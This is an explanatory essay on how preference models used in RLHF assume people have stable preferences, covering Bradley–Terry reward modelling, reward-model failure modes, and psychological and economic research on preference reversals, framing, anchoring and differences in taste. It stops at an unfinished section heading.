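# What causes the preferences people express, and when a preference model learned from some people holds for others

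## What is a preference model, and what does it assume about people?

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options a person will choose. Statisticians have fitted such models to paired comparisons since at least the 1950s. AI developers now fit them to people's choices between a chatbot's answers and use them to guide the chatbot's training. Most of these choices come from paid workers, and most of the people who later use the chatbot never supplied any. Whether a model of the workers' choices also holds for the users depends on what makes people choose as they do: what they want, what they believe, the situation they are in, and how the question is put to them.

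### How choices become training data

Preference models became important through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) takes the standard form of RLHF from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it replies to questions instead of just continuing the text. Next they ask people to compare answers, and use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the last stage, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits this shift. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.

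Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing, and because many tasks have no answer key. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Nobody can write a formula for which poem is better, but a reader can still pick one.

An annotator, the person whose choices become training data, sees a prompt and two answers, usually from a recent version of the model in training, and marks the better one. The details vary. One early interface at Anthropic offered an eight-step scale between the two answers, with no midpoint for a tie. The InstructGPT team had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs). Most of this detail never reaches the reward model, because developers usually reduce each judgement to a chosen and a rejected answer. Meta did use the strength of preference in training for Llama 2, but dropped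 this for Llama 3 when the gains shrank with scale.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, includes a record from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. A standard reward model receives the prompt, the two answers and that choice. The person may have cared about the correct name, the fuller sentence or the note of caution, but the label is the same in each case.

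### The Bradley–Terry model

Bradley and Terry published the usual formula for such data in 1952. Take two answers, a and b, to the same prompt, with scores r(a) and r(b). The probability that a person picks a is

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The model then predicts that about 73 judgements in 100 will favour a and 27 will favour b.

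Two annotators agree with each other less often than either one chooses the higher-scored answer. At a gap of 1, two people who judge independently will make the same choice about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators typically agree on about 65% of such questions. If every pair of answers had the same gap, that figure would correspond to a gap of about 1.2. So in ordinary preference data, roughly a quarter of judgements favour the lower-scored answer.

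To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss over all recorded choices. For one choice it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With a gap of 1 in favour of a, the loss is 0.31 for a label that favours a and 1.31 for a label that favours b. If 73 of 100 labels favour a, the average loss is about 0.58. Increasing the gap to 5 would cut the loss on each of those 73 labels to almost zero but raise it to 5 on each of the other 27, so the average would rise to 1.36. The average loss is lowest when the predicted share of labels favouring a matches the observed share, which here means a gap of almost exactly 1.

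The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the model can learn only that difference. Adding 10 to both scores leaves every prediction the same. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own arbitrary offset. For example, scores of 4 and 3 for two recipes fit the data exactly as well as −10 and −11. If a recipe scores 4 and a condolence letter scores −10, we can't tell from the scores which one people liked more. In principle, this does no harm in the reinforcement-learning stage, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change which answer is best. It matters when a developer ranks answers to different prompts in a single list and keeps the top ones.

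Liu and colleagues show the same thing in another way. If the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the *differences* between the two answers' features. Anything that is the same for both answers cancels out, including the annotator's age or profession, so adding either as another term would change nothing. These traits can affect a prediction only if the weight on some feature of the text, such as length, depends on them.

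### Preference data in training today

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. According to Lambert, developers combine it with instruction tuning and with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 checkable prompts. The final training stage for DeepSeek's R1 model combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a similar division in Seed1.5-Thinking, which uses verifiers where a check exists and a learned pairwise reward model for open-ended tasks. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and then train one final model to match them. Kimi K3 used nine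 specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten.

Many preference labels now come from language models instead of people. Developers prompt a model to compare answers, or to grade them against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that particular prompt. An AI comparison costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Academic experiments find that AI labels do about as well as human ones on standard tests, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. They don't disclose what mix of human and AI labels they use.

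Neither checkable rewards nor AI judges settle whose preferences count. Checkable rewards suit tasks such as arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong for everybody, so preference data are still used for qualities on which people can reasonably differ, such as tone, length and format. AI judges are known to rate longer answers and their own writing more highly, and they usually apply one standard to all users. For example, the judging prompt from MT-Bench, an early and influential chat benchmark, contains instructions to judge impartially on criteria such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, but no description of the person who asked the question.

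### Three assumptions about people

The standard procedure assumes that each person has a preference between the two answers. The usual justification for putting preferences on a numerical scale is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they are complete, consistent and satisfy two further conditions. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, argues that essentially none of the conditions are true of RLHF data, because preferences drift during labelling and shift with framing. The Bradley–Terry formula requires somewhat less, since it allows for inconsistent people as long as their inconsistency behaves like random noise around stable scores. Drift and framing effects do not behave like that, and if people form a preference only while answering,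 there may be no stable score.

The procedure also assumes that the task measures the preference. Annotators work for pay, under long written instructions, on questions that somebody else may have asked. Lambert leaves open whether they follow the instructions or their own values. The effect of a wrong assumption here is hard to predict in general. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward. It also shows that, under extra conditions, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Both results concern learning from demonstrations, where a person performs the task, so they suggest a risk for learning from comparisons but give little basis for estimating its size.

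Finally, the model uses one score function for everyone. The score r(a) depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who is judging. Pitis and colleagues point out that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the asker is a doctor. The 27 people in 100 who chose b may have wavered and might choose a tomorrow, or they may be doctors who would choose b every time. If each person judges the pair once, both cases produce the same data and the same gap of 1. This hardly matters for the question about the South African president, since almost everyone wants the right name. Still, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes the inability of one reward function to represent a diverse society as a fundamental problem, meaning one that better engineering within RLHF will not remove.

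### How reward models fail

*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) sorts reward model failures into misspecified models, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralisation.

A misspecified model has the wrong form for the choices it is supposed to describe. Suppose a person always picks A over B because A is more accurate, B over C because B is shorter, and C over A because C is friendlier. To predict these choices, Bradley–Terry would need scores with r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three the same score, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair.

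When preferences are ambiguous, the label doesn't show what the person was judging. A reader's notes on *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (2024) include a poker example. A player bets heavily on a seven and a two, a terrible starting hand, against a pair of aces, and wins by luck. People would prefer the winner's play if they judged the result, but the loser's if they judged the decision.

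Misgeneralisation means that a model fits its training data but goes wrong elsewhere, and the standard example is a bias towards length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers appear too often among the chosen ones, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) offers a partial explanation: reward models memorised the training pairs that didn't fit the pattern, and rewarded superficial features such as length on unfamiliar pairs. Correcting this bias is difficult because people sometimes do want the longer answer. Two methods that reduced the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured longer answers.

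### New texts, new situations, new people

A reward model may be used in several kinds of new setting. For example, it may have to score new texts, such as answers from a language model with a different style. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an accuracy of 72.3% on familiar kinds of prompt and answer, and drops of up to 7% for one class of reward model when a different language model wrote the answers.

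The model may also be used in new situations, such as with another subject, language or purpose. Translating the prompts in the same experiment lowered scores by only about two points. A change of purpose seems harder to handle. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark, takes four answers in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits a legal query, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Four current reward models averaged between 65% and 70%, even though the prompt stated what the user wanted.

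The survey divides its tests of generalisation into new responses, new questions and new domains. It has no category for new people, the subject here. When only the judge changes, the prompt and both answers can be identical to those in the training data. The model then receives the same input and makes the same prediction, 73% for a, even in a population where 40% would choose a. A test on new labels from the original annotators would not reveal the error, however large the test. Lambert lists as an open question in the field whether preferences that workers express in a professional setting transfer to the people who end up using the product.

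## Do people have a preference before they are asked for it?

In the Bradley–Terry model, each choice is a noisy reading of two scores that are assumed to exist before anyone asks about them. Many psychologists doubt this assumption. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often construct a preference while they answer, using whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic contrasts this view with its main rival by quoting an exchange between baseball umpires. One umpire says "I call them as I see them", like a person who has a preference and reports it with some error. Another says of the pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them", like a person whose preference forms as they answer.

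Slovic limits this claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) edited a book of the same title that extends the idea to law, marketing and environmental policy.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of *procedure invariance*. If someone already prefers A to B, they should put A first when asked in either of two equivalent ways.

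### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with about the same average payout. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet is worth $3.95 and the long shot $3.94.

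In the first experiment, 173 male students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They should not have asked more for the bet they liked less. But the students chose the safe bet 51% of the time and gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet was rare, and 144 students never did it.

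Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answers could produce this. In their model, each student truly prefers one bet but sometimes reports the wrong one when choosing or pricing. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, the observed combinations of choice and price determine p(1 − p). This product can't exceed 0.25, but the data give about 0.29, so no value of p fits.

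Random error could explain why students so rarely priced the safe bet higher only if nearly all of them truly preferred the long shot. But then they could have chosen the safe bet half the time only if they were choosing almost at random, and they weren't. When students priced the safe bet higher, they had chosen it 73% of the time, compared with 48% when they priced the long shot higher. They also rated their preferences as fairly strong, averaging 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 4, and just as strong when their prices contradicted their choices.

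Reversals were less common, but still occurred, when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked other students for buying prices instead of selling prices. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after long individual instructions and three chances to settle each answer. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. The experimenter then tried to talk 11 students out of their inconsistent answers. Six changed something after a little persuasion. Three gave way only after the experimenter showed them a "money pump", a series of trades, each acceptable by the student's own answers, that left the student with fewer points and no bets. Two refused to change anything. One student said the value of the long shot changed when it appeared alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

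In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test with customers at a Las Vegas casino and found the same effect as in students. In one pair of bets that Slovic describes, both were worth nine chips on average, at 25 cents a chip. The customers chose each bet about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

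### Economists try to remove the reversals

David Grether and Charles Plott saw that this was a serious problem for economics, which explains choices by what people most prefer. Their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), presents experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They drew up 13 objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. So economists ran the sessions, offered special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and controlled for income and the order of the tasks. The reversals persisted. Other economists then raised the stakes, or put the money on the desk in front of the participant. Putting the money on the desk lowered the rate of reversals somewhat, but many people still reversed.

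Incentives alone were not enough to prevent preference reversals, but a market with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency at least reduced them. Slovic credits this result to Chu and Chu, and to an early version of Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996). He says these experiments eradicated the reversals, whereas Collins and James (2015) describe Cox and Grether's result more cautiously, as a reduction.

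### How the form of the answer changes the weights

People may reverse their preferences because of how they price bets. A price is a sum of money, and the description of the long shot above already contains one, the $16 prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss. Probabilities are hard to convert into dollars, so the adjustment is rough and usually too small. This hardly matters for the safe bet, since a 99% chance of $4 needs almost no adjustment, but the long shot needs to come down from $16 to about $4. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while those for safe bets averaged seven cents below it.

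People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. They can compare the odds, then the prizes, and so on. The second experiment included 49 pairs of bets, so Lichtenstein and Slovic could check which features mattered for choices and which for prices. The relative size of the prizes had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of people who priced the long shot higher, and −0.03 with the number who chose the safe bet. Differences in the possible loss had a strong effect on choices (a correlation of 0.82) but no effect on prices.

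Slovic, Griffin and Tversky later turned this into a general *compatibility hypothesis*: a feature gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. The hypothesis implies that reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. When they replaced cash with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week of free films, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The hypothesis also implies that reversals should occur without gambles. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked people about two payments, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

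Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also worked out which answer caused the reversals. Suppose a person chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. They are then offered a choice between each bet and $5 in cash. If they take the cash over the long shot, they overpriced the long shot. If they prefer the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet, their preferences are circular, because they also chose the safe bet over the long shot. Only about 10% of reversals were circular. In almost two-thirds, the person had simply overpriced the long shot.

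Choices have a bias of their own, so they don't necessarily reveal a truer preference than prices do. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described this bias in 1988 as the *prominence effect*: people give more weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose than when they set a value. In one of their problems, people chose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose directly, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Based on their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The proposed explanation is that "it saves more lives" is a good reason for a choice and easy to defend, while filling in a number forces people to decide how much a life is worth.

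Compatibility and prominence both change the *weights* people give to the attributes. A person may know that more money is better and that fewer deaths are better, but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other, so the task helps set the rate.

### The same deaths, described differently

The wording of the options can have a similar effect even when the task stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read that programme A would save 200 people, while B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under C, while D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds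 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it has the same outcome as A. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, their model of how people evaluate risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life makes less difference than the one before. The wording moves the reference point. Suppose, for simplicity, that the value of a gain is the square root of the number of lives saved, and the value of a loss is minus the square root of the number of lives lost. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the certain option has the higher value, at √200 ≈ 14.1, compared with a third of √600 ≈ 8.2 for the gamble. When they are described as deaths, the gamble has the higher value, at two-thirds of −√600 ≈ −16.3,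 compared with −√400 = −20 for the certain option. Prospect theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the change of reference point is enough to reverse the choice.

Prospect theory puts the same stable value function behind both choices and makes the reversal predictable from the wording, so it does not imply that people choose at random. *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2020) challenges even this amount of stability. Experimenters often measure attitudes to risk by offering a gamble against several sure sums. For a 1% chance of winning £400, worth £4 on average, the usual list of sure sums runs £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20 and so on up to £400, with five of the seven sums above £4. Kusev and colleagues tested 240 people, half on gains and half on losses. Those who judged gains saw both this list and one with sums spaced evenly around £4. Only 31%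 of the results for unlikely gains counted as risk-averse with the usual list, whereas 87% of the results for gains did with the evenly spaced lists, whether the gain was likely or not.

Some of this change may come from the scoring. The method takes the midpoint between the highest sum a person refuses and the lowest they accept. Someone who always values the gamble at £3 would refuse £2.70 and accept £7.30 on the usual list, so the method would give them a value of £5 and class them as risk-seeking. On the even list they would refuse £2.80 and accept £4, which gives £3.40, and the method would class them as risk-averse even though their preference had not changed. After the change of list, people still mostly avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses, as one part of prospect theory predicts.

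### Opinions that change between interviews

A similar dispute about surveys of political opinion began before the work on gambles. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on the matter and answered anyway, because the interviewer expected an answer. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*.

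Suppose a share s of people always give the same answer, and the rest toss a coin each time. The share who repeat their earlier answer is then s + (1 − s)/2. If that share is 0.65, s is 0.3, so 30% of people would have an opinion and 70% wouldn't. Converse had another reason for this interpretation. If people had real opinions that changed gradually, their answers should have differed more after four years than after two. On a question about whether to leave electric power and housing to private business, they differed about as much after two years as after four.

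However, these figures fit just as well if people have stable opinions but sometimes report them wrongly. Suppose that everyone has a permanent opinion, with equal numbers on each side, but that 23% of answers are wrong because the question is vague or the person's mind wanders. Then, as before, about 65% of people will repeat their earlier answer, however long the gap between interviews. Even three interviews can't separate the two explanations, since both imply that 47.5% of people will give the same answer every time. In 1975 Christopher Achen argued that measurement error explained the changes in people's answers, and estimated that the underlying attitudes were quite stable once he allowed for it. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder added that averages of many questions on the same subject are much more stable than answers to single questions, which makes sense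 if errors cancel out but is hard to explain if most people have no opinion.

John Zaller's theory, which he developed with Stanley Feldman and published in a 1992 book, falls somewhere in between. People have many *considerations*, or reasons for leaning one way or the other, and these often conflict. Someone asked about public housing might think of a homeless neighbour one day and a tax bill the next. People answer from the few considerations that happen to come to mind. If 60% of a person's considerations favour a policy and they answer from a single one each time, they will say yes 60% of the time and repeat their earlier answer only 52% of the time. If 90% favour it, they will repeat their answer 82% of the time.

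In Zaller's theory, a person's mix of considerations can be stable even when their answers aren't, so averaging several answers measures something real. But the average also depends on the question, which affects what considerations come to mind. People who have just been asked about taxes will think more about their tax bills. Random error can't explain such a shift, or the 50-point gap in the disease problem, because random errors don't all go in the same direction. Asking the same question more times would only measure the shifted average more precisely.

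### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) proposes that an early answer can be nearly arbitrary, and that people then keep their later answers consistent with it. This would explain why people's choices usually look orderly even if they construct their preferences. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked whether each student would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

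Students whose numbers were in the top fifth of the class offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. So each student's prices were consistent with each other but not with other students' prices. For example, students with the highest numbers offered about $28 for the ordinary wine, more than twice what students with the lowest numbers offered for the better one.

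The size of this anchoring effect is in doubt. Each fifth contained only about 11 students, and later results have mostly been weaker. Maniadis, Tufano and List revisited the work and found a more modest effect, according to the Nottingham School of Economics. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that these new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* reports very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) note in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that anchors reliably shift factual estimates, while results for preferences have been inconsistent. The broadest estimate comes from *Anchoring in Economics*, Maniadis's meta-analysis of 53 studies, which found a moderate effect, smaller than in the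 early work. So irrelevant numbers probably do change the prices people state, but the threefold difference is not a reliable estimate of how much.

### Does experience uncover a preference or create one?

Plott, who had tried with Grether to remove the reversals, offered a different account in 1996, the *discovered preference hypothesis*. He proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice and incentives to discover them. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive. As they see the consequences, their choices come closer to what they really want, and eventually they also take account of how other people will behave. On this account, most of the experiments above recorded people's choices before they had discovered their preferences.

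The markets that removed the reversals are good evidence for Plott's view. So is the finding that most reversals come from overpricing the long shot. A person who asks $6 for a bet and then prefers $5 in cash to the bet has made something very like a mistake, and practice can correct mistakes. But harsh penalties for inconsistency also give people a reason to become consistent in any way they can. A better test would give people different starting points and see whether their answers converge with experience, as they should if people are discovering a preference.

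Ariely and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 132 people at MIT, mostly students. Participants heard an unpleasant 30-second tone, and some then considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents or for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would require to hear the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, in nine rounds with real payments. People who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had considered 10. Ariely and colleagues report that experience with the tone did not reduce the effect. Since the participants knew exactly what they were pricing, the result is some evidence against Plott's view, although nine rounds in a laboratory are much less experience than most people have with a product like coffee. The doubts about the size of anchoring effects apply here too.

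Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, think that people sometimes have a preference before they are asked for it and sometimes don't. In their example, a father-to-be buying his first pushchair can't tell whether a heavy one will be stable or just hard to manoeuvre, while a mother who has owned a heavy one is certain that she wants a light one. In their first study, 84 students learned about a set of annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. Some only read descriptions, some also heard the noises, and some chose between pairs. Preferences settled fastest among students whose choices involved real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more money. In two further studies, making a choice and repeating it both made preferences more stable. People with experience therefore give steadier answers, but this doesn't show that they had the preference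 from the start. The mother may have learned from her first pushchair what she had always wanted, or she may have formed a new preference by using it.

### Why prices can look steadier than choices

If the method of asking can change the answer, it helps to know which methods are least sensitive to irrelevant details. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences…*, a paper in *Management Science*, reports 22 studies on this question. The studies compare people who chose between options with people who stated a price for each, while varying a detail that shouldn't affect their answers.

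In one study, 604 people considered two lotteries with real payouts. The first gave a 50% chance of 50 cents, and the second gave an 80% chance of $1.50 and a 20% chance of losing 10 cents. When people chose which ticket to receive, 93% took the second, but when they owned both and chose which to give up, only 58% kept it. Among people who stated prices, the corresponding figures were 93% and 90%.

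Other studies added a decoy, an option that few people want but makes a similar option look better. For example, people compared a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away with a four-star one 15 minutes away. Adding a one-star restaurant, also 15 minutes away, raised the share choosing the four-star one from 33% to 63%. Among people who priced a dinner at each restaurant, the share who priced the four-star one higher went from 2% to 6%, which could be chance.

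The proposed reason is that setting a price makes people think of what similar things cost, which brings in comparisons from outside the question. If so, the advantage should disappear when the options differ only in ways that have little to do with market prices. A study with 1,601 people tested this by relabelling the same figures. When apartments differed in their distance from work and the date of their last renovation, a decoy moved choices from 19% to 43% but had no clear effect on prices (44% without the decoy and 39% with it). When the renovation figures were relabelled as minutes to the supermarket, the decoy moved choices from 49% to 65% and prices from 48% to 57%. That change in prices is only marginally significant, so the evidence for this limit is weaker than the evidence for the main effect.

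Prices are not necessarily a better measure of what people want. In the restaurant study, a third of people chose the closer restaurant when there was no decoy, but almost nobody priced it higher. The prices were steady partly because people know that five-star meals cost more, even if they would rather not drive to one. In another study, British participants imagined moving to an American city. Telling them that rents there were twice as high raised the median price for the larger apartment from $950 to $1,725, but had no significant effect on which apartment they chose. The prices they gave were partly estimates of the market price. This may also explain why decoys have little effect on prices but social security numbers do affect them. The business students had no market price in front of them, so the number was one of the few things they could start from.

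### Which preferences look stable

People's answers are most stable when they can see that one option is better in every way. Tversky and Kahneman asked 86 people to choose between two gambles. The first had a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, and the second had a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. Everyone chose the second. But when the same outcomes were split into two separate decisions, 73% of another group picked the two parts that add up to the worse gamble, and only 3% picked the two that add up to the better one. This group also preferred more money, but they didn't see that the preference applied to their choices.

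Rankings within a familiar category, such as a good wine over an ordinary one, also seem to hold up well. So do choices between things that people have used and had to trade off, as with the mother and her second pushchair. People's answers seem much less stable when they are asked how much of one good they would trade for another, such as public money for lives or extra driving for a better meal, especially if they have never had to make that trade. Their answers are least stable when they have to name an amount on an open scale, such as a price for a keyboard.

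The headline rates exaggerate how often this matters in ordinary life, because the experimenters looked for close calls. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the bets' average payouts, so a small change in the weight people gave each feature could reverse their ranking. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much the margin matters. The shift from 72% to 22% in the disease problem corresponds to a change of about 2.2 in the difference between two scores. If the original difference were 5, the same change would only lower the predicted share from 99% to 94%. At a difference of 1.2, roughly what the usual rate of agreement between annotators implies, it would turn a 77% majority into a 27% minority. Few details of wording are likely to affect comparisons between chatbot answers this much, but many of those comparisons are close enough for a smaller effect to change the result.

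## Can choices show why two people differ?

Two people may see the same question in the same words, each answer it consistently, and still disagree. Suppose Ruth and Owen each ask a chatbot how to fix a dripping tap at home, and both see the same two answers. One lists five steps. The other lists the same steps but also explains how a tap works and why it drips. Ruth picks the short answer and Owen picks the long one.

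Owen and Ruth may have different tastes, if Owen enjoys finding out how things work and Ruth doesn't. They may have different beliefs, if both only want a tap that doesn't drip but Owen thinks long answers are more reliable. Their circumstances may differ, for example if Ruth's tap has got worse and water is running onto her floor. Or they may decide differently, if Ruth reads both answers while Owen always clicks the one on the right.

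These causes produce the same two labels but lead to different predictions. Suppose 100 people make this choice and 60 pick the long answer. If the other 40 picked the short one only because their floors were wet, nobody in a new group with wet floors will pick the long one. If the split comes only from tastes, and the new group has similar tastes, 60% will pick it. If the 60 trusted long answers and would otherwise prefer a short one, nobody will pick the long one if they are told that both answers are equally reliable. If 60 people always click on the right and 40 on the left, swapping the answers will reduce the long one's share to 40%.

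Ruth's choices are most useful for predicting Owen's if only their circumstances differ, since a developer can look at what Ruth picks when her floor is dry. If their beliefs differ, the developer also has to know what Owen believes, and the prediction will fail once he learns more. If their tastes differ, the developer needs choices from Owen, or from people who share his tastes. If Owen clicks without reading, Ruth's choices will predict his clicks poorly, but they may be a better guide than his own clicks to which answer would help him.

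### Same tastes, different costs

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, try to explain differences in behavior without differences in taste. They propose that there is no disputing about tastes, as the Latin title says, because tastes are stable and much the same in everyone. People usually take the phrase to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to taste. In their view, economists should look for differences in prices and incomes when people behave differently. They call appeals to taste "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down".

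Ordinary prices can't explain why Ruth and Owen differ, since both answers are free. But Stigler and Becker have a broader idea of price. They assume that people don't ultimately want the goods they buy. They want things that they make for themselves out of goods, time and skill, such as a warm home or the enjoyment of a concert. In symbols, a household maximises

U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs).

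The function U represents tastes and is the same for everybody. The inputs differ between people, so the cost of making one more unit of Zᵢ differs too. Economists call this cost a *shadow price*.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the taste stays the same while the skill of listening grows. Suppose an hour of someone's time is worth $20. A novice who gets one unit of enjoyment from an hour of Mozart pays $20 for it, while a practised listener who gets four units pays $5 for each. The practised listener enjoys music more because each unit of enjoyment costs less. The price is lower still for young people, because listening now also builds skill they will use for many years.

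In the same way, Owen may have picked up some plumbing from a relative, so he learns a lot from five minutes with the long answer. It would only confuse Ruth, but after the same training she would choose as he does.

Stigler and Becker also include beliefs and ways of deciding in their account. They argue that advertising leaves tastes alone and makes people believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give them more of what they already want. Habits save the cost of deciding. In their model of a shopper who looks for a good price only now and then, the best number of purchases between searches is

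r = √(2C / δp),

where C is the cost of a search, p is the price of the item, and δ is the rate at which the shopper's price rises with each purchase after a search. If a search takes $5 worth of time, the item costs $10, and the price rises by 1% with each purchase, r is 10. So someone who returns to the same shop again and again without checking prices elsewhere may have the same tastes as someone who compares prices every time, but find searching more expensive.

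This account can explain any difference in choices by assuming another difference in skill. If Owen's choice of the long answer counts as evidence that he is good at reading long answers, no choice could ever show that tastes differ. Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. They derive some testable predictions from it. A lasting change in the economy should affect young people's behaviour more than old people's, since the old have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills. A tax should reduce addicts' use of a good only slightly if the good makes later enjoyment harder to get, as heroin does, and more if it makes later enjoyment easier, as music does.

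These predictions work because age and taxes can be measured without looking at the choices they are supposed to explain. A developer would need a measure of Owen that is also independent of his choices, such as a short plumbing test. Even then, some differences might remain unexplained. Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation of "why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart", which is very close to an explanation of why tastes differ.

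### Same weights, different properties in view

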